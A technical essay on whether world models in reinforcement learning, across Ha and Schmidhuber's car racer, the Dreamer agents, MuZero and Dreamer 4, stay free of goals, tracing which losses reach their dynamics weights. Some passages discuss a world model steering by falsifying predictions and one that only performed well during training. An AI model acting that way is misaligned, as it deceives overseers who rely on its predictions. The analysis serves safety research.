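# Do separately trained world models in reinforcement learning stay free of goals?

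## World models, policies and what "goal-directed" means here

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by acting and receiving a numerical score. Some agents contain a world model, a learned network that predicts what the agent will observe next, usually given the actions it takes. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* compares it to a snow globe, a miniature of the environment in which a system can try out a decision before committing to it. A separate component, the policy, chooses the actions. This division appeals to people who worry that AI systems may acquire harmful goals, because prediction seems to require no goals. Whether a world model is free of goals depends on how engineers train it and on what "goal" means.

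### An agent in a maze

Take a small robot in a maze with one exit. Its situation at any moment, here the square it stands on, is the state. Its actions are steps up, down, left and right. It receives a reward of 1 on reaching the exit and 0 at every other step. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into probabilities over actions. Getting out sooner should count for more, so designers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ slightly below 1 and add them up:

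return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps following its policy. Murphy (2025) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and about 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. Value therefore rises towards the exit, and a robot with the right value for every square could get out by always moving to the neighbouring square with the highest value. The critic is the component that estimates value. It learns by adjusting its estimate for the current square towards the reward just received plus γ times its estimate for the next square.

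A real robot sees only the view in front of it, and doors in different parts of the maze may look the same, so it has to build an internal description from its history of views and moves. When a network computes that description in compressed form, researchers call it the latent state. In Murphy's account, a dynamics model first predicts the next latent state from the current one and the chosen action, and an update then corrects the prediction when the new view arrives. An encoder compresses the incoming camera image. A decoder can turn a predicted latent state back into an image, and the world model learns from the difference between that image and the real one.

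The networks are trained with gradients. A loss measures how wrong an output was, and its gradient gives the change to each network weight that would reduce the loss. The gradient is computed backwards through every part that contributed to the output. Suppose the critic takes the latent state as its input. When its estimate is wrong, the gradient passes back through the critic into the encoder and dynamics model, and changes them so that value becomes easier to read off the latent state. An engineer can prevent this by inserting a stop-gradient between the latent state and the critic. The critic still receives the same numbers, but its loss no longer changes the encoder or dynamics model. A stop-gradient does not remove information about value that the latent state holds for other reasons.

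### Learning the policy directly, or learning a model first

The robot could learn without a world model, by trying things and adjusting its policy or value estimates according to the rewards it received. This "model-free" approach works, but it needs a lot of experience. Murphy notes that strong model-free methods for Atari games use millions of frames, equal to many days of play, to reach a level that people reach in minutes.

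The alternative is to learn how the maze responds to actions and then use that knowledge, mainly in one of two ways. In decision-time planning, the agent runs the world model forward on many sequences of actions, scores the imagined outcomes and takes the first action of the best sequence. It then repeats this from its new position. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, plans like this. In imagination training, which the Dreamer family of agents uses, the policy practises on sequences that the world model generates, so that it can later act without a search.

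Planning at decision time is slower, but Murphy points out an advantage that bears directly on safety: engineers can train the world model on data with no rewards in it, and afterwards optimise any reward function they like. Move the exit, and the model of the corridors still holds. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) describes a recent agent close to this pattern. Its controller proposes candidate actions in the light of a stated goal, a frozen language model predicts the state that would follow each of them, step after step, and a separate procedure rates the imagined results against the goal. The goal enters from outside and cannot alter the predictor's weights. (Freezing does not undo whatever earlier training put into the language model, of course.)

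Few reinforcement-learning systems separate the two stages this cleanly. A policy that trains against a finished model tends to reach situations that the data never covered, where the model's predictions are unreliable and the policy learns the wrong thing. The usual remedy is to alternate, using the partly trained policy to gather new data for the model and then using the improved model to train the policy further. This works better, but the model no longer develops independently of the reward-seeking policy.

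### Why the separation matters for alignment

Alignment researchers want AI systems to pursue what people intend, but nobody knows how to write that as a reward function, and any data on people's wishes is only a proxy for them. A good enough predictor might already contain a concept of what people want, since it has to predict a world with people in it. John Wentworth sets out this hope in *Alignment By Default* (2020). A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains the trees but doesn't label them, so the hard part is identifying them. Real networks don't have the capacity to track every molecule. Wentworth expects them to rely instead on "natural abstractions", concepts that summarise the information about an object that is relevant far away from it. He observes that in many trained networks "tree" does correspond to a single neuron or a simple direction in the activations. He gave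 about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple representation of human values. Given such a representation, he gave only a 10–20% chance that a second system, trained on human feedback with access to the first, would become aligned by using it. A suitable concept may also not exist. *Natural Latents* (2025) derives conditions that guarantee that a concept in one model translates into another, but for some distributions of data no concept meets them.

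All this assumes that the predictor is only a predictor. If training has already produced an agent with goals of its own, pointing a planner at one of its concepts does not remove those goals, and its predictions may no longer be honest. *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) depends heavily on this assumption. It proposes training a world model solely on predictive accuracy, locating a particular human inside it, inferring what that person values, and using those values in a hand-written search over actions. Under this plan, a world model that simulates malign agents in order to predict them would be tolerable, as long as the procedure does not mistake one of them for the human. A world model that had itself stopped pursuing accuracy, and only performed well during training, would be a major problem. The proposal considers simulation more likely. Even so, one contributor who had treated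 misalignment inside the learned parts as a side issue came to call it the main problem with the approach. Thane Ruthenis, whose *Research Agenda* (2025) aims at an "inert" world model with no agent on top, also concedes that making one safe is far from trivial.

### Three things "goal-directed" can mean

People who ask whether a world model is goal-directed may have any of three properties in mind, and the properties are not equally worrying.

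The mildest is **value content**, meaning information about reward or value that someone can read from the latent state. Researchers usually test for it with a probe, a small network trained to recover the quantity from the model's activations. A positive result is easy to get. In the maze, a latent state that records the robot's position and the layout already determines the distance to the exit, and therefore the value of an optimal route. It is more informative to compare the result with that of the same probe on a model trained without reward. If value is much easier to read from the reward-trained model, reward probably shaped it. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers can alter the relevant activations and check whether the predictions change.

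**Internal planning** is computation inside the network that compares possible courses of action by their outcomes. Predicting what follows from a given step to the left does not qualify, because it compares no alternatives. Evidence of planning would include a probe that can decode several future steps from the network's activations, preferably for rejected options as well as the chosen one. It would be stronger evidence if researchers edited the decoded plan and the output changed to match.

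Finding value content or planning in a network doesn't show that the goal belongs to the network. Suppose a model is trained to predict camera footage of a mouse in the maze, where some cheese is hidden. To predict the mouse well, the model may have to represent where the cheese is, and perhaps work out the mouse's best route to it. A probe would then find both value content and planning, but the goal involved would be the mouse's. If the mouse were replaced with one that dislikes cheese, a good predictor would, after seeing enough of the new mouse's behaviour, predict that mouse's movements instead. The same applies to a model that predicts people.

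**Steering**, the serious case, means choosing outputs for their effects on the world. A world model's outputs are predictions, so it would steer by distorting them to bring about some effect when something acts on them. For example, a model might falsely predict a wall, causing the robot to turn back and stay in corridors that are easy to predict. One false wall wouldn't prove steering, since models make mistakes. To test for it, a researcher would keep the observations the same and vary only whether the robot acts on the predictions. A consistent shift towards outputs with a particular effect would be strong evidence of steering. Finding no shift would mean little if the network had no way to tell the two conditions apart.

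Behaviour alone is a poor guide to a system's goals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to walk to a goal square in text-based grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. When a locked door was on the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the door was removed and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. Someone who saw only those mistakes might conclude that its goal was to collect keys. Its accuracy also fell as the grids got larger and had more walls, which could look like a weakening goal but may only reflect limited ability.

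Arghal and colleagues therefore probed the activations too. They recovered a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, as well as plans several moves long, and the model's actions broadly agreed with both. This is encouraging for the method, but the agent they studied had an assigned task, so the result doesn't show how often the same probes would give false positives on a plain predictor.

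*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. A tennis player's behavior can fit both the goal of winning the match and the goal of winning it by some margin, and researchers who look for goals in a network's activations also struggle to define what counts as a goal. On this view, a positive finding shows only how well a formal model fits the system. That seems right about any single score for goal-directedness. The objection is weaker for narrower questions, such as whether a prediction changes when something is going to act on it, because an experiment can answer them whether or not we call the result goal-directedness.

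### Three routes by which value gets in

The most obvious way for information about reward to enter a world model is through the training loss. If engineers train the model to predict reward or value, or let the critic's gradient flow into it, they directly train its weights to represent what earns reward. MuZero's model learns from rewards, values and search results, while Dreamer's learns mainly from observations. A stop-gradient between the critic and the model can block the critic's loss, and leaving out the reward and value targets removes the rest of this direct training signal.

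The data are harder to clean. Whoever or whatever acted while the recording ran, the behaviour policy, decided which parts of the world the model would see. In Murphy's formulation the model's loss is an average of its errors over the states and actions that the policy visits. A robot that is good at finding the exit seldom enters dead ends, so a model that learns from its travels becomes accurate along the rewarding corridors and vague elsewhere. More gets in if the engineers do not give the model the actions. What it has to learn is then

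p(next view | history) = Σₐ π(a | history) × p(next view | history, a)

where π is the behaviour policy and the sum runs over the possible actions a. The policy is now part of the prediction target, and predicting well means predicting what an exit-seeking robot would do. Supplying the actions removes that factor but leaves the uneven coverage.

Selection happens outside the network. A team trains several world models with different architectures, settings or random seeds, builds an agent on each, and keeps the model whose agent scores best. The team has then chosen that model for reward, even though no reward gradient trained it. This choice can matter because a more accurate model isn't always more useful. Murphy describes how a model of limited capacity can cut its error by getting the background pixels right while neglecting the small moving objects that matter for control. Selection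 exerts much weaker pressure than a gradient, which adjusts weights throughout the network at every training step. Picking the best of 1,000 candidates conveys at most about ten bits of information (log₂ 1,000). But the effect accumulates as researchers keep building on the designs that scored well, and a stop-gradient can't block it.

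## Which training signals reach the world model in MuZero, Dreamer and Dreamer 4

Value can enter a world model by several routes, and the training loss is the easiest to check because researchers publish their losses. A loss changes the dynamics model only if its gradient reaches the model and the optimiser (the procedure that applies gradients to weights) then updates the model's weights, since a gradient can pass through the model without changing it.

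### World Models: reward comes last

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained the parts of a car-racing agent one after another. They began with 10,000 drives by an agent that acted at random, and recorded its actions and the images it saw. On the images they trained a vision component, which learns to squeeze each frame into 32 numbers and to rebuild the frame from them. A memory component then learned to predict the next compressed frame. It is a recurrent network, meaning that it carries an internal state h from one step to the next, and its output is a probability distribution:

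P(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ)

Here z is the compressed frame and a is the action. Vision and memory together form the world model. The controller came last, and it computes steering, acceleration and braking as weighted sums of z and h.

Reward was first used in that last step. Ha and Schmidhuber tuned the controller's 867 parameters with an evolutionary algorithm, which scores many settings by the reward they earn and generates new settings near the better ones. The method needs no gradients, and the world model's 4.8 million parameters stayed fixed. The data did not favour the rewarding parts of the track either, because the driver in the recordings acted at random, though random driving also leaves some situations out of the data.

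The finished agent averaged 906 points over 100 trials, where 900 counts as solving the task. When the controller could read only the compressed frame and not the memory's internal state, it averaged 632. So a network that had never received a reward signal still gave a very simple controller the information it needed to drive well. Ha and Schmidhuber kept the controller small because evolutionary methods work poorly with millions of parameters, and safety is not part of their argument.

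Their second experiment shows that prediction and reward can be hard to separate. The agent dodges fireballs in a version of the shooting game Doom, and it trains entirely inside the world model. Its reward is the number of time steps it stays alive. The agent can learn to survive only if the simulation includes death, so a good model of this game has to predict the event that determines the whole reward.

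### DreamerV2: reward shapes the model, value does not

The Dreamer agents put a similar division into a continuous cycle: the agent acts, the world model learns from the growing record of experience, and the policy practises inside the model. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, describe the second version, DreamerV2, as having a world model "trained separately from the policy". That is accurate, but it does not mean separately from reward. At each time step the world model's loss has four terms:

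−ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(γₜ | hₜ, zₜ) + β KL[q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ)]

The latent state consists of h, a recurrent summary of the past, and z, which also draws on the current image x.

The image term is large when the decoder gives the real image a low probability. It sums errors over 4,096 pixels, so it provides a rich training signal at every step, with or without a reward.

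The reward term does the same for a single number, the reward r just received. This term could matter most where the image term is weak. DreamerV2 did badly at Video Pinball, and Hafner and colleagues suspect that the image loss did little to make the model represent the ball, which takes up one pixel.

The discount term trains the model to predict whether the episode is over. Its target is 0.999 during play and 0 at the end. In a game that ends when the player runs out of lives, this is close to a survival signal.

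The last term, the KL divergence, measures how far the dynamics model's prediction of z, made without the current image, is from q, the encoder's distribution for z given that image. Training reduces this difference by improving the prediction, with a weight of 0.8, and by making the encoder's output easier to predict, with a weight of 0.2. The factor β is 0.1 for Atari games and 1 for simulated robots.

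The reward predictor takes h and z as input, so its gradient flows back into the encoder and into the recurrent network that computes h. That network is half of the dynamics model. The other half, which predicts the next z from h, receives no reward gradient, because its output isn't used to predict rewards on recorded data. But this half is still affected indirectly, because it learns to predict codes that the reward gradient has helped to shape.

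Immediate reward is a much narrower signal than value. In the maze, a loss on reward trains the model to recognise the exit, but not to estimate how far away it is. DreamerV2's world model gets no value signal, and Hafner and colleagues found that also blocking the reward signal before it reached the latent state changed scores little on average.

### How a gradient can pass through a model without changing it

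After updating the world model, Hafner and colleagues hold it fixed while the actor and critic learn from imagined sequences of 15 steps. The critic's loss updates the critic alone. The actor is more confusing, because it can learn in two ways. With the first, called Reinforce, the agent samples actions and makes those that turned out better than the critic expected more likely. This requires no gradient through the dynamics. The second, dynamics backpropagation, calculates how the imagined return V would change if the action changed slightly. For a single step, with ψ standing for the actor's weights,

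∂V/∂ψ = (∂V/∂z₁) × (∂z₁/∂a₀) × (∂a₀/∂ψ)

The middle factor describes how the next latent state responds to the action, and it comes only from the dynamics model. The gradient therefore passes through the world model to reach the actor. But the optimiser uses it to update only the actor's parameters, ψ, so this gradient doesn't change the world model.

DreamerV1 trained its actor entirely in this second way. DreamerV2 uses it for simulated robots and relies on Reinforce for Atari. A diagram of either agent may show an arrow from value back through the dynamics model, and a reader could easily take it for a training signal. In both agents it is only part of the actor's calculation. (The first version's world model differs little here: in the implementation that PyTorch, a machine-learning library, provides, its loss has image, reward and KL terms.)

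The world model stays fixed only for one round of policy training. It then learns again from a dataset that includes the improved actor's experience, so the policy still affects it through the data.

### DreamerV3 lets the critic in

The third version of Dreamer has the same basic design. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) group the world model's losses into a prediction loss for images, rewards and episode endings (weight 1), a dynamics loss that improves the forecast of the next latent code (weight 1), and a representation loss that makes the code easier to forecast (weight 0.1). They switch off the dynamics and representation losses whenever these fall below about 1.44 bits, so that the model doesn't make its codes predictable by removing information from them.

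The new version trains the actor slightly more cleanly than the old one, because it uses Reinforce everywhere and no longer needs the return's gradient through the dynamics. The critic still learns from imagined sequences, with a loss scale of 1, but it now also learns from recorded experience, with a scale of 0.3, to improve value estimates in environments where rewards are hard to predict. For each recorded state, the agent imagines a continuation, and the resulting return serves as an estimate of the state's value. The critic's targets combine these estimates with the recorded rewards.

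The latent states for the recorded experience come from the encoder and the recurrent network, which are learning from the same batch. The critic's error will flow back into both unless a stop-gradient blocks it. It is hard to tell from the published algorithm whether this happens in DreamerV3. The formula for the critic's loss lists only the critic's own parameters, which suggests that the loss changes nothing else. But Hafner and colleagues describe an experiment in which they stop "task-specific reward and value prediction gradients" from shaping the representations, and there would be no value gradients to stop if the critic's loss never reached the world model. According to a caption in the longer preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), reward and value gradients also improve performance on some of the tasks.

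The code gives a clearer answer. According to *DreamerV3 in a nutshell*, PyTorch's documentation of its reimplementation, the original code includes the critic loss on recorded data. In the reimplementation, this loss also trains the world model's representation, because gradients flow back through the loss's inputs to the network that produced them. The main critic loss doesn't reach the encoder this way, because it is computed on imagined sequences that start from detached states. The PyTorch developers warn that the original code keeps changing and that its settings can differ from those in the published experiments. Still, the wording of the ablation points the same way, so DreamerV3's world model very likely does learn from value.

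The value gradient changes the weights of the encoder and the recurrent network. Like the reward gradient in DreamerV2, it does not reach the image decoder or the layers that predict the next code from h. The effect of each loss depends on the size of its gradients as well as its scale, so a scale of 0.3 does not mean that value supplies 30% of the training signal. The image loss still sums errors over thousands of pixels.

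Describing "Dreamer" as a world model trained apart from its agent fits DreamerV2 rather well, at least for value, but fits DreamerV3 rather badly. A single stop-gradient in front of DreamerV3's replayed critic loss would keep that loss from training the world model, as in DreamerV2.

### MuZero has one network and one loss

MuZero goes much further. Strictly speaking it has no world model at all, if a world model is a network that predicts observations. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, define it by three functions with a shared set of parameters θ:

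s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)
rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)
pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation function h turns past observations, such as a Go position, into a latent state s⁰. The dynamics function g takes a latent state and a candidate move and returns a predicted reward r and the next latent state. The prediction function f predicts a policy p and a value v from any latent state.

The agent chooses a move by tree search. It simulates sequences of moves with g, uses f to evaluate the resulting states and decide which moves to try next, and explores promising branches more. How often it visited each first move determines the search policy π, from which it samples its actual move. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari.

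For training they take a stretch of recorded play, start from the observations at time t, and apply g repeatedly to the moves that the agent really made. At each of these K unrolled steps they compare the three predictions with three targets:

lₜ(θ) = Σₖ₌₀ᴷ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

They set K to 5. The reward target u is the reward that the game paid out. The value target z is the final result in board games. In Atari it is the sum of the next n discounted rewards plus the search's own estimate of the value after them:

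zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿνₜ₊ₙ

The policy target π is the search policy from that point in the game. The last term merely discourages large weights.

If the value predicted for three moves ahead is wrong, the gradient passes back through f, three applications of g, and then h, changing the weights of all three. An error in the predicted policy takes the same path. The loss has no image term to counteract these gradients, and nothing requires the latent state to match the board or the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues see this as an advantage because the agent is free to invent whatever internal rules lead to the most accurate planning.

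MuZero's dynamics model is not trained separately from its policy. Both are parts of one network and learn from the same loss, which is the dynamics model's only source of training. The aim is for the model to give correct value calculations, a property called value equivalence, even if it leaves out other information about the environment.

The target for MuZero's policy term is the result of a search for high reward, and the search uses MuZero's own predictions. As the network learns to predict the search's result, the next search improves and produces new targets. One variant, MuZero Reanalyze, reruns the search on old recordings with the latest weights. Even with a fixed set of recordings, the training targets would therefore keep changing with the network's estimates of which actions lead to high reward.

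Some results suggest that MuZero's trained weights do work that would otherwise be left to search. In Atari, MuZero still played well with a single simulation, which amounts to choosing moves from the policy output alone. In Go, it slightly exceeded AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program that was given the rules, although it used 16 processing blocks for each position in the search tree and AlphaZero used 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that each application of the dynamics function may deepen the analysis of the position. If so, the dynamics function helps evaluate positions as well as predict what a move leads to. This conjecture rests on playing strength, and neither result identifies a plan in the dynamics weights.

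Schrittwieser and colleagues argue that training the representation, the model and the planner separately prevents the model from being optimised for effective planning, and that its errors may compound as the planner looks further ahead. They also argue that a model trained to reconstruct images uses most of its capacity on irrelevant detail. Both arguments are reasonable, but the Atari scores give them only weak support. Hafner and colleagues compared the two systems at 200 million frames, where DreamerV3 reached a median of 830% of a human gamer's score and MuZero reached 693%. They did not test board games, where precise lookahead matters more and MuZero is strongest.

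### Dreamer 4: a predictor first, an agent later

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, which returns to something like the 2018 order on a far larger scale. The agent learns to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the real game during training. Its dynamics model is a transformer, the type of network used in large language models. It processes a sequence of tokens, which here stand for parts of an image, actions and other inputs, and uses an operation called attention to pass information between them.

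In the first phase, a network called the tokenizer learns to compress video frames by rebuilding them, often with many image patches missing. The researchers freeze it and train the transformer on the compressed frames. They mix each clean frame z₁ with random noise z₀,

z̃ = (1 − τ)z₀ + τz₁

and the transformer learns to recover z₁ from the mixture, the earlier frames and the player's actions. When τ is 0 only noise is left of the current frame, so the transformer has to predict it from the history. A further term teaches it to do so in a few large steps instead of many small ones. Where a video comes without actions, a learned placeholder fills in for them, and the transformer has to anticipate the player's choices as well. Nothing in this phase refers to a task, a reward or a value.

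The second phase turns the predictor into an agent. Hafner and colleagues add agent tokens to the sequence, each carrying a code for one of 20 tasks. Two small output networks, or heads, read the result hₜ at the agent token. One learns to predict the human player's actions, the other the rewards:

−Σₙ₌₀⁸ ln p(aₜ₊ₙ | hₜ) − Σₙ₌₀⁸ ln p(rₜ₊ₙ | hₜ)

In this phase, the reward and policy losses change the weights of the dynamics transformer as well as the heads. Hafner and colleagues therefore keep applying the video loss so that the transformer doesn't lose what it has already learned.

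They are milder than MuZero's. The policy target is what a person did, not what a search for reward recommends, and eight steps ahead is 0.4 seconds of play, so the reward loss has a very short horizon. But the researchers apply the action loss only to recordings in which the player accomplishes one of the tasks, so the transformer learns to anticipate people who are succeeding at something. (They apply the video loss only to an unfiltered sample, to avoid over-optimistic predictions.)

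Reinforcement learning comes in the third phase. The transformer generates imagined play, the reward head scores it, and a new value head learns to estimate the return. Hafner and colleagues update only the policy and value heads and keep the transformer frozen, so neither the value loss nor reward maximisation changes the dynamics weights. They also penalise the policy for moving far from a frozen copy of the earlier policy, which imitates people.

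### What the attention mask blocks

From the second phase on, one transformer contains both the predictor and the agent's task-dependent parts. An attention mask lets the agent tokens attend to everything else in the sequence, including the images and actions, but stops all other tokens from attending to the agent tokens. The encoding of the current task can therefore influence the predicted future only by changing which action the policy chooses.

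Hafner and colleagues call this mask "crucial" for avoiding causal confusion. Suppose that most recordings labelled with the task of mining iron show players who then find iron. If the image tokens could attend to the label, the transformer could improve its predictions by making iron appear whenever that label is present, almost regardless of what the player does. A policy trained in such a model would learn that its actions hardly matter. With the mask, the same scene and actions lead to the same prediction under every task, apart from random variation. This property is also valuable in a safe predictor, because changing the agent's task can't make the predictions more favourable.

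The mask does not stop gradients, however. Because the agent tokens draw information from the image tokens, when the policy head mispredicts an action, the gradient flows back through the agent tokens into the computations on the images. This can push the transformer to represent whatever helps predict skilled play, even though the task label stays hidden from the video prediction. A stop-gradient between the two kinds of token would remove only part of this influence, because the transformer processes both with shared weights. Removing all of it would require freezing the transformer before the second phase or giving the agent tokens their own network.

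Freezing the transformer in the third phase is effective, but it is done to save computation. In a footnote, Hafner and colleagues report that finetuning the whole transformer during reinforcement learning brings small additional benefits and takes more computation. They add that anyone who does this has to keep applying the video, reward and policy-prior losses to preserve those functions, which implies that reinforcement learning alone would damage the predictor. The small benefit is encouraging for designs that keep the model fixed, but a developer with spare computing power would still have a reason to unfreeze it.

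The best test case in Dreamer 4 is therefore the transformer at the end of the first phase, which has learned to predict human play from video and actions alone. Running the same probes on it before and after the second phase would show what the action and reward losses add.

### Mixed cases, and the systems side by side

EfficientZero and TD-MPC2 fall between Dreamer and MuZero. EfficientZero keeps MuZero's search and its reward, value and policy losses, and adds a loss that trains the predicted latent state to match the encoding of the actual next frame. TD-MPC2, which Hafner and colleagues describe as combining a policy network with classical planning, also trains its dynamics to predict the next encoding, together with reward and value. Its policy learns from the latent states without changing them.

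In both agents, the observation signal is weaker than Dreamer's image loss. The target is an encoding of the image, and reward and value help train the encoder. If the encoder drops a detail that has no bearing on reward, the dynamics model is not penalized for failing to predict it.

The table shows which signals update the weights of each dynamics model. "Policy" covers any loss on predicted or chosen actions.

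| System | Observation | Reward | Value | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Models, car racing | Yes | No | No | No |
| DreamerV1 and DreamerV2 | Yes | Yes | No | No, though the actor's gradient may pass through |
| DreamerV3 | Yes | Yes | Very likely, from recorded data | No |
| MuZero | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, from search |
| EfficientZero | Yes, as an encoding | Yes | Yes | Yes, from search |
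| TD-MPC2 | Yes, as an encoding | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dreamer 4, video pretraining | Yes | No | No | No |
| Dreamer 4, agent finetuning | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, from human play |
| Dreamer 4, reinforcement learning | No, frozen | No, frozen | No, frozen | No, frozen |

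## What theory says about models shaped by value or by behaviour

Knowing which losses update a dynamics model isn't enough to tell what the model will contain. A network trained only on values might still learn a complete model of its environment, and one trained only on observations might still learn about somebody's goals. Several theoretical results narrow the possibilities, but most concern ideal models that minimise a loss exactly. They show what such a model must contain and what it may contain, but much less about what gradient descent will find in a particular network.

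### Value equivalence

Reinforcement-learning algorithms often compute values by repeating a single step. Take a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state. The step, called the Bellman operator, is

T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

where the policy chooses the action a and the environment then produces the next state s′. Repeating the step turns any starting function into the policy's true value function, v_π. An agent with a learned model can run the same calculation on predicted rewards and transitions, which gives a second operator, T̃_π.

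Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model for planning only has to get this step right. For a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, a model is value equivalent to the environment if

T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

They argue that a network with too little capacity to predict everything should predict what the planner will use. On small problems, such as a grid of four rooms, they compared this criterion with ordinary maximum-likelihood prediction of the next state. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when the models were most restricted.

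How much such a model can get wrong depends on the sets of policies and functions. Each extra policy or function is another test, so fewer models pass. With |S| states, |A| actions, m independent policies and k independent functions, the passing models have at most |S|(|S||A| − mk) free dimensions. A transition model for a maze with 100 squares and four actions starts with 39,600 free dimensions. With four independent policies, ten independent functions can leave 36,000 free, while 100 leave none, so only the true model passes.

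In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) relax the requirement. Only the final values have to be correct:

ṽ_π = v_π for every π in Π

where ṽ_π is the value of the policy inside the model. Even when Π contains every policy, many different models can satisfy this. Planning doesn't suffer, because any policy that is optimal in such a model is also optimal in the real environment. But the model can be badly wrong about other things. If the background of an image never affects value, the model can give it any dynamics at all. It can even get the agent's movements wrong, as long as the errors cancel out. One model that Grimm and colleagues sampled for the four-room grid moved the agent diagonally, which the real grid doesn't allow, and still gave every policy its correct value. Someone who checked the agent's plans by watching its imagined routes would get a false idea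 of where it was about to go.

### Two rooms that become one

Suppose a robot can go left into a red room or right into a blue one. Entering a room gives no reward. Leaving either room gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With a discount of 0.9, going left and going right each have a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

A model that merges the rooms has both actions leading to the same place, and leaving that place gives a reward of 1. This model makes no value error for any policy, so it is properly value equivalent, and a loss on reward and value does not penalise it for failing to distinguish the colours.

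Later the designers decide that only the blue room should give a reward. The true values are now 0 for left and 0.9 for right. If the designers keep the dynamics and retrain only the reward predictor, it must assign the same reward to both rooms, because the model represents them as one. If the agent visits each room equally often, the best estimate is 0.5, which gives both actions a value of 0.45. No other estimate would help, since both actions would still have the same value.

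The 2020 definition can detect the problem if someone has included among its test functions the function v that is 1 in the blue room and 0 in the red. For this v, the true Bellman step gives 0 for left and 0.9 for right, and the merged model fails because it can't reproduce both. Proper value equivalence never tests v, because no policy has v as its value function under the original reward.

Value-shaped training can therefore remove concepts that people might later want to find in the model. This is a problem for Wentworth's hope of finding a ready-made concept of human values in a predictor. Suppose a factory model learns only from production figures. A machine may lose the same minute of production whether it stops because it has run out of material or because someone's hand is caught in it, so training doesn't require the model to distinguish the two until someone changes the reward.

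The theory permits this loss of detail but doesn't require it. Networks often have enough spare capacity to keep the detail, and MuZero's policy loss can require them to keep it. For example, if the exit is on the left in the red room and on the right in the blue room, the model has to distinguish the rooms to predict the next move. A loss on images protects the colours more directly, because a decoder can't reconstruct the right room from a latent state that doesn't record which room it is.

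### How closely MuZero fits the definition

Grimm and colleagues analyse a simplified version of MuZero's loss, without the policy term:

ℓ(sₜ) = Σₖ₌₀ᴷ [ (Vₜ₊ₖ − v(zᵏ))² + (rₜ₊ₖ − r̃(zᵏ))² ]

Here zᵏ is the latent state after k steps of the model, r̃ is the predicted reward and V is the value target. They prove that for some constant C,

C × E[ℓ] ≥ ‖v_π − T̃_πᴷ v_π‖²

The right-hand side is the squared loss for proper value equivalence. It measures how much the true values of π change when recalculated by running the model for K steps. If they don't change, π has the same values in the model as in the environment.

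The proof has three steps:

1. The average of a squared error is at least the square of the average error. A small MuZero loss therefore forces the model's expected rewards and values close to the true ones.
2. The change on the right-hand side is at most the sum of three errors: the critic's own error, the model's error in predicting value K steps ahead, and its reward errors along the way.
3. Terms in the MuZero loss limit each of those errors, and C collects the factors that come from the discount and the number of steps.

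So reducing the simplified loss to zero also reduces the value-equivalence loss to zero. The derivation assumes that the tree search's value estimate equals the network's, and that the largest value error anywhere is at most a fixed multiple of the average error over the states the policy visits. The second assumption is hard to believe for states the policy almost never reaches. In a random environment, the targets are noisy, so even a perfect model has a positive loss and the bound may be loose.

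The bigger limitation is that the result covers only the policy that gathers the data, while the guarantee about optimal planning requires correct values for all deterministic policies. Grimm and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by also training MuZero on the value functions of its earlier policies, and its median score over 57 Atari games improved. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that, in practice, MuZero's model becomes less accurate for policies unlike the one that collected its data.

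Value training can also distort how a model represents chance. Suppose a door leads to treasure worth 1 half the time and to an empty room worth 0 otherwise. A MuZero-style loss compares the value of one predicted outcome with the value of one real outcome. If the model samples from the true probabilities, the two values differ half the time and the average squared error is 0.5. A model that always predicts a non-existent third place worth 0.5 has an error of only 0.25. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, prove more generally that when a model samples its predictions, the expected loss includes the variance of the model's own value predictions, so training favours models with too little variance. They correct the loss by estimating that variance and subtracting it.

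The original MuZero avoids the formal problem because its dynamics are deterministic, and Voelcker and colleagues show that a deterministic model can be enough for correct values one step ahead. But such a model uses one latent state to represent several possible futures. This works for choosing an action, but it is much less useful to an overseer who wants to know whether a disaster is possible, because a guaranteed middling outcome and an even chance of disaster may have the same value.

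### Prediction when nobody supplies the actions

Training on observations keeps the colours of the rooms, but it can also bring in the goals of whoever made the recording. A model that predicts without being given the actions has to average over them, weighting each by its probability under the behaviour policy, as the formula for prediction without actions showed. It must predict the policy's effect on what happens next correctly, but it need not store the policy as a separate part.

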